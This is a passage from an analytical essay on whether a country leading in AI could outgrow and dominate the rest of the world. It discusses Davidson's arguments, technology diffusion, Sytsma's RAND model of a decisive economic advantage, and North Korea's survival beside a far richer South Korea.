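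No country is self-sufficient, so refusing to trade would be expensive at first. Davidson replies that if every country lost the same proportion of its output, a leader that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. It could use that prospect to demand favourable terms and avoid the loss. Small economies usually lose more from autarky than large ones, which helps his argument unless the leader depends on imports such as Taiwanese chips.

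Members of a bloc might also worry that a majority of the bloc would later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### How fast followers can copy

Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of techniques through trade, copying, hiring or theft, the most persuasive objection. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt what others had invented. Secrecy is hard to maintain. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that more computing time improved the results. Davidson says the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.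 Rivals can also learn how a robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

Companies would do much of the spreading. An American company that sells a robot abroad is paid for the robot but not for everything the buyer's country learns from it, so it will make the sale even if this shrinks the American lead. To prevent that, Washington would have to ban profitable sales, including those to friendly democracies, and accept slower growth at home. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made this effort, but he is unsure that it would. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

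A critic of the essay replied online that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, while AI progress could be faster. If engineers take two years to copy a foreign machine while the leader advances 100 times as fast as today, the copy will be out of date by the equivalent of 200 years of present-day progress. The critic also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would do the secret work, leaving few people to bribe.

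Davidson answered that the followers would also have AI, whereas the critic had imagined them with only human engineers. If AI can design a machine 100 times faster, it should be able to copy one at least that much faster, because copying starts with a working example. When they discussed a follower whose AI was six months behind, Davidson accepted that copying might be too slow, since six months at 100 times today's speed is worth 50 years at today's pace. But he expects the burst of software progress to slow eventually, perhaps while factories and robots still have years of growth ahead, and followers could catch up then.

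Downloadable Chinese models currently lag the frontier by well under a year on most estimates. This supports Davidson in one respect, since a lagging regime would have AI as well as human engineers to do its copying. But those estimates come from a period when AI progress was nowhere near 100 times its usual speed, and a regime that downloads a model still needs the chips to run it.

### Sytsma's model of a lasting lead

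*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when an early lead fades and when it grows. It simulates a leader and a follower over 20 years and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Sytsma calls an advantage decisive when the gaps reinforce one another and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

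Without the leader's temporary head start and the limits on hardware, the core of the model is

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use. The term β measures how much a country learns about improving AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. Sytsma assumes λ_z is negative, which means followers tend to catch up in use. But λₓ is negative if copying closes the gap in quality, and positive if good AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

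If λₓ is positive, the lead keeps growing. If it is negative, the lead still grows whenever βρ is larger than λₓλ_z. For example, if both λs are −0.2, each gap would shrink by nearly a fifth a year on its own, and λₓλ_z is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01) and grows if they are both 0.9 (βρ = 0.81).

A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but it can also protect the lead. A leader that earns more from AI can buy more chips and power stations, use its AI more widely, and learn more from doing so. This can happen even if the follower can copy the technology.

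Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of parameters. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he gives a median time of about 10 years when AI improves itself and 14.5 years when it does not.

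These percentages do not measure how likely a lasting lead is in the real world. Sytsma chose λₓ at random between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs assumed from the start that a lead in AI quality feeds itself. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5 per cent, produced one. The result depends mostly on λₓ, which is close to what Davidson and his critic were arguing about. Sytsma also had to guess the upper limit of 0.50, which assumes, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed survives copying.

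He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income reached five times its own. A strong campaign to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Acting early generally worked better than acting forcefully later. Few lagging regimes besides China could mount such a campaign.

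### The two Koreas

Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military dominance, which he says depends partly on deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy objected to Davidson that a country's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy before nuclear weapons, but that a second-strike capability breaks that connection. The United States can dominate neither Russia nor North Korea, though its economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's.

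North Korea has lived beside a far richer rival for decades. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's income was 1.87 million won per person in 2025, or 3.6 per cent of the South's (The Korea Times, 2026). The South is therefore about 28 times as rich per person and, with twice as many people, about 56 times as rich in total. The gap per person was also about 28 times in 2021 (The Asia Business Daily, *North Korea's Economy Shrinks Again Last Year*, 2022) and was slightly larger in between, at 29.7 times in 2023 and 29.2 in 2024 (Korea Economic Institute, *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*).

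The estimates are rough because North Korea publishes no statistics and the bank has to rely on intelligence and trade data, but no plausible error would close a gap this large. South Korea probably overtook the North in the 1970s, so the Kim family has ruled the poorer Korea for about half a century, mostly without nuclear weapons.

North Korea has recently kept pace partly by selling weapons and soldiers to Russia. CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026) says analysts believe it receives money, food, energy and military technology in return. A lagging country can evidently still have something a stronger one wants. If automated factories made shells cheaply and robots replaced infantry, the regime would have less to sell.

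The size of a gap is also a poor predictor of when a regime will fall. The Soviet leadership gave up its rivalry with the United States when American output was only about twice Soviet output, and East Germany collapsed when its income per person was perhaps a third to a half of West Germany's. North Korea shows that a regime can survive being very poor beside a rich neighbour, but not what would happen if the neighbour's technology were a century ahead.

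### What a much richer rival could try

A rival could try to buy the regime's elite. Suppose North Korea's regime depends on 10,000 officials and officers, and South Korea offers each of them $5 million to defect. The total would be $50 billion, which is about one and a half times North Korea's national income but less than 3 per cent of South Korea's. So a rich rival can already afford the bribes. But an official who accepts alone risks his family's lives and leaves the regime in place. Thae Yong-ho, North Korea's deputy ambassador in London, defected in 2016, and the government carried on without him. The offer would work only if many important people accepted at once and trusted the rival to keep its promise.

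AI could make this harder by reducing the number of people a ruler needs and helping him watch the rest. It could also make a few defectors much more valuable, especially the engineers who control his automated forces.

Withholding technology would keep the regime behind, but past sanctions suggest that this alone seldom removes a government. It might work better combined with bribery. For example, if the rival developed drugs that added decades to people's lives, officials might want them more than money. This example is speculative, and the ruler could try to steal the drugs or get them from a friendlier country.

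A rival could also grow where the regime has no territory to defend. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. In his example, a country with 90 per cent of world output takes 90 per cent of the resources in the solar system. Those resources could make its lead permanent, whereas otherwise the lead would shrink once technology stopped improving and everyone else had copied it. He does not know whether the first country to arrive could take more than its share. If it could not, expanding into space would only preserve an existing lead.

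Threatening nuclear war over a solar collector would be no more believable than threatening it over a trade embargo. The regime could instead explode a warhead in orbit. An American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites in 1962, though industry far from Earth would be much safer. One of Davidson's readers argued that a country with most of its industry and many of its people in space would have little to fear from nuclear retaliation, but its government would presumably still care about its cities on Earth.

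Finally, a rich enough rival could pay for a disarming force even at a terrible cost-exchange ratio. Suppose a regime spends 5 per cent of its income on nuclear forces, and its rival has to spend $10 to cancel each dollar. The rival's burden depends on how much larger its economy is:

| Rival's economy compared with the regime's | Share of the rival's income needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 25% |
| 56 times | 0.9% |
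| 1,000 times | 0.05% |

So an unfavourable ratio protects a regime mainly from rivals of similar size. A rival with 1,000 times the regime's income could spend $200 for each dollar the regime spends and still use only 1 per cent of its own income. Yet the United States already has roughly that advantage over North Korea and has not disarmed it, partly because no amount of spending can make it certain that an untested attack would destroy every weapon. Davidson replied to Winter-Levy that a country with a massive economic lead would eventually develop technology that could remove a rival's second-strike capability. He may be right, but he gave no date, and a regime might last for decades before then.

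### If the entrenched regime leads

The country that outgrows the others could itself be a dictatorship. Davidson's main doubt about the United States is whether it would stop its companies from spreading its technology. An autocrat can ban exports with less concern for lost profits or for voters who dislike excluding friendly democracies. Davidson also describes a small group that seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. That group could block any trade that helped other countries catch up.

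China is the obvious candidate among present autocracies. Sytsma's shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage* article suggests that China's ability to use technology widely and build infrastructure quickly could give it an advantage even without the best models. If so, export controls that deny it those models might not prevent this.

Such a regime would have little to fear from foreign armies or sanctions as long as it stayed ahead. But a rival that grew faster could still overtake it, so it would not have the strong defensive advantage that Assadi says would let a community stop competing. Other countries' nuclear weapons would also limit what it could do to them. If Winter-Levy is right that the United States cannot dominate North Korea despite being much richer, then China could not easily dominate the United States even if it became much richer.

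A small regime would find it much harder to outgrow everyone else, even with the best AI. Davidson considers a company that owns $1 trillion of factories and machines while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. The company would need about nine doublings to overtake the others if they did not grow. Davidson estimated one doubling a year for the period soon after AGI, so the company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI for nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible. China, with about a fifth of world output, would need to double only twice relative to everyone else to reach half. For now it lacks the chips to run AI workers on that scale.
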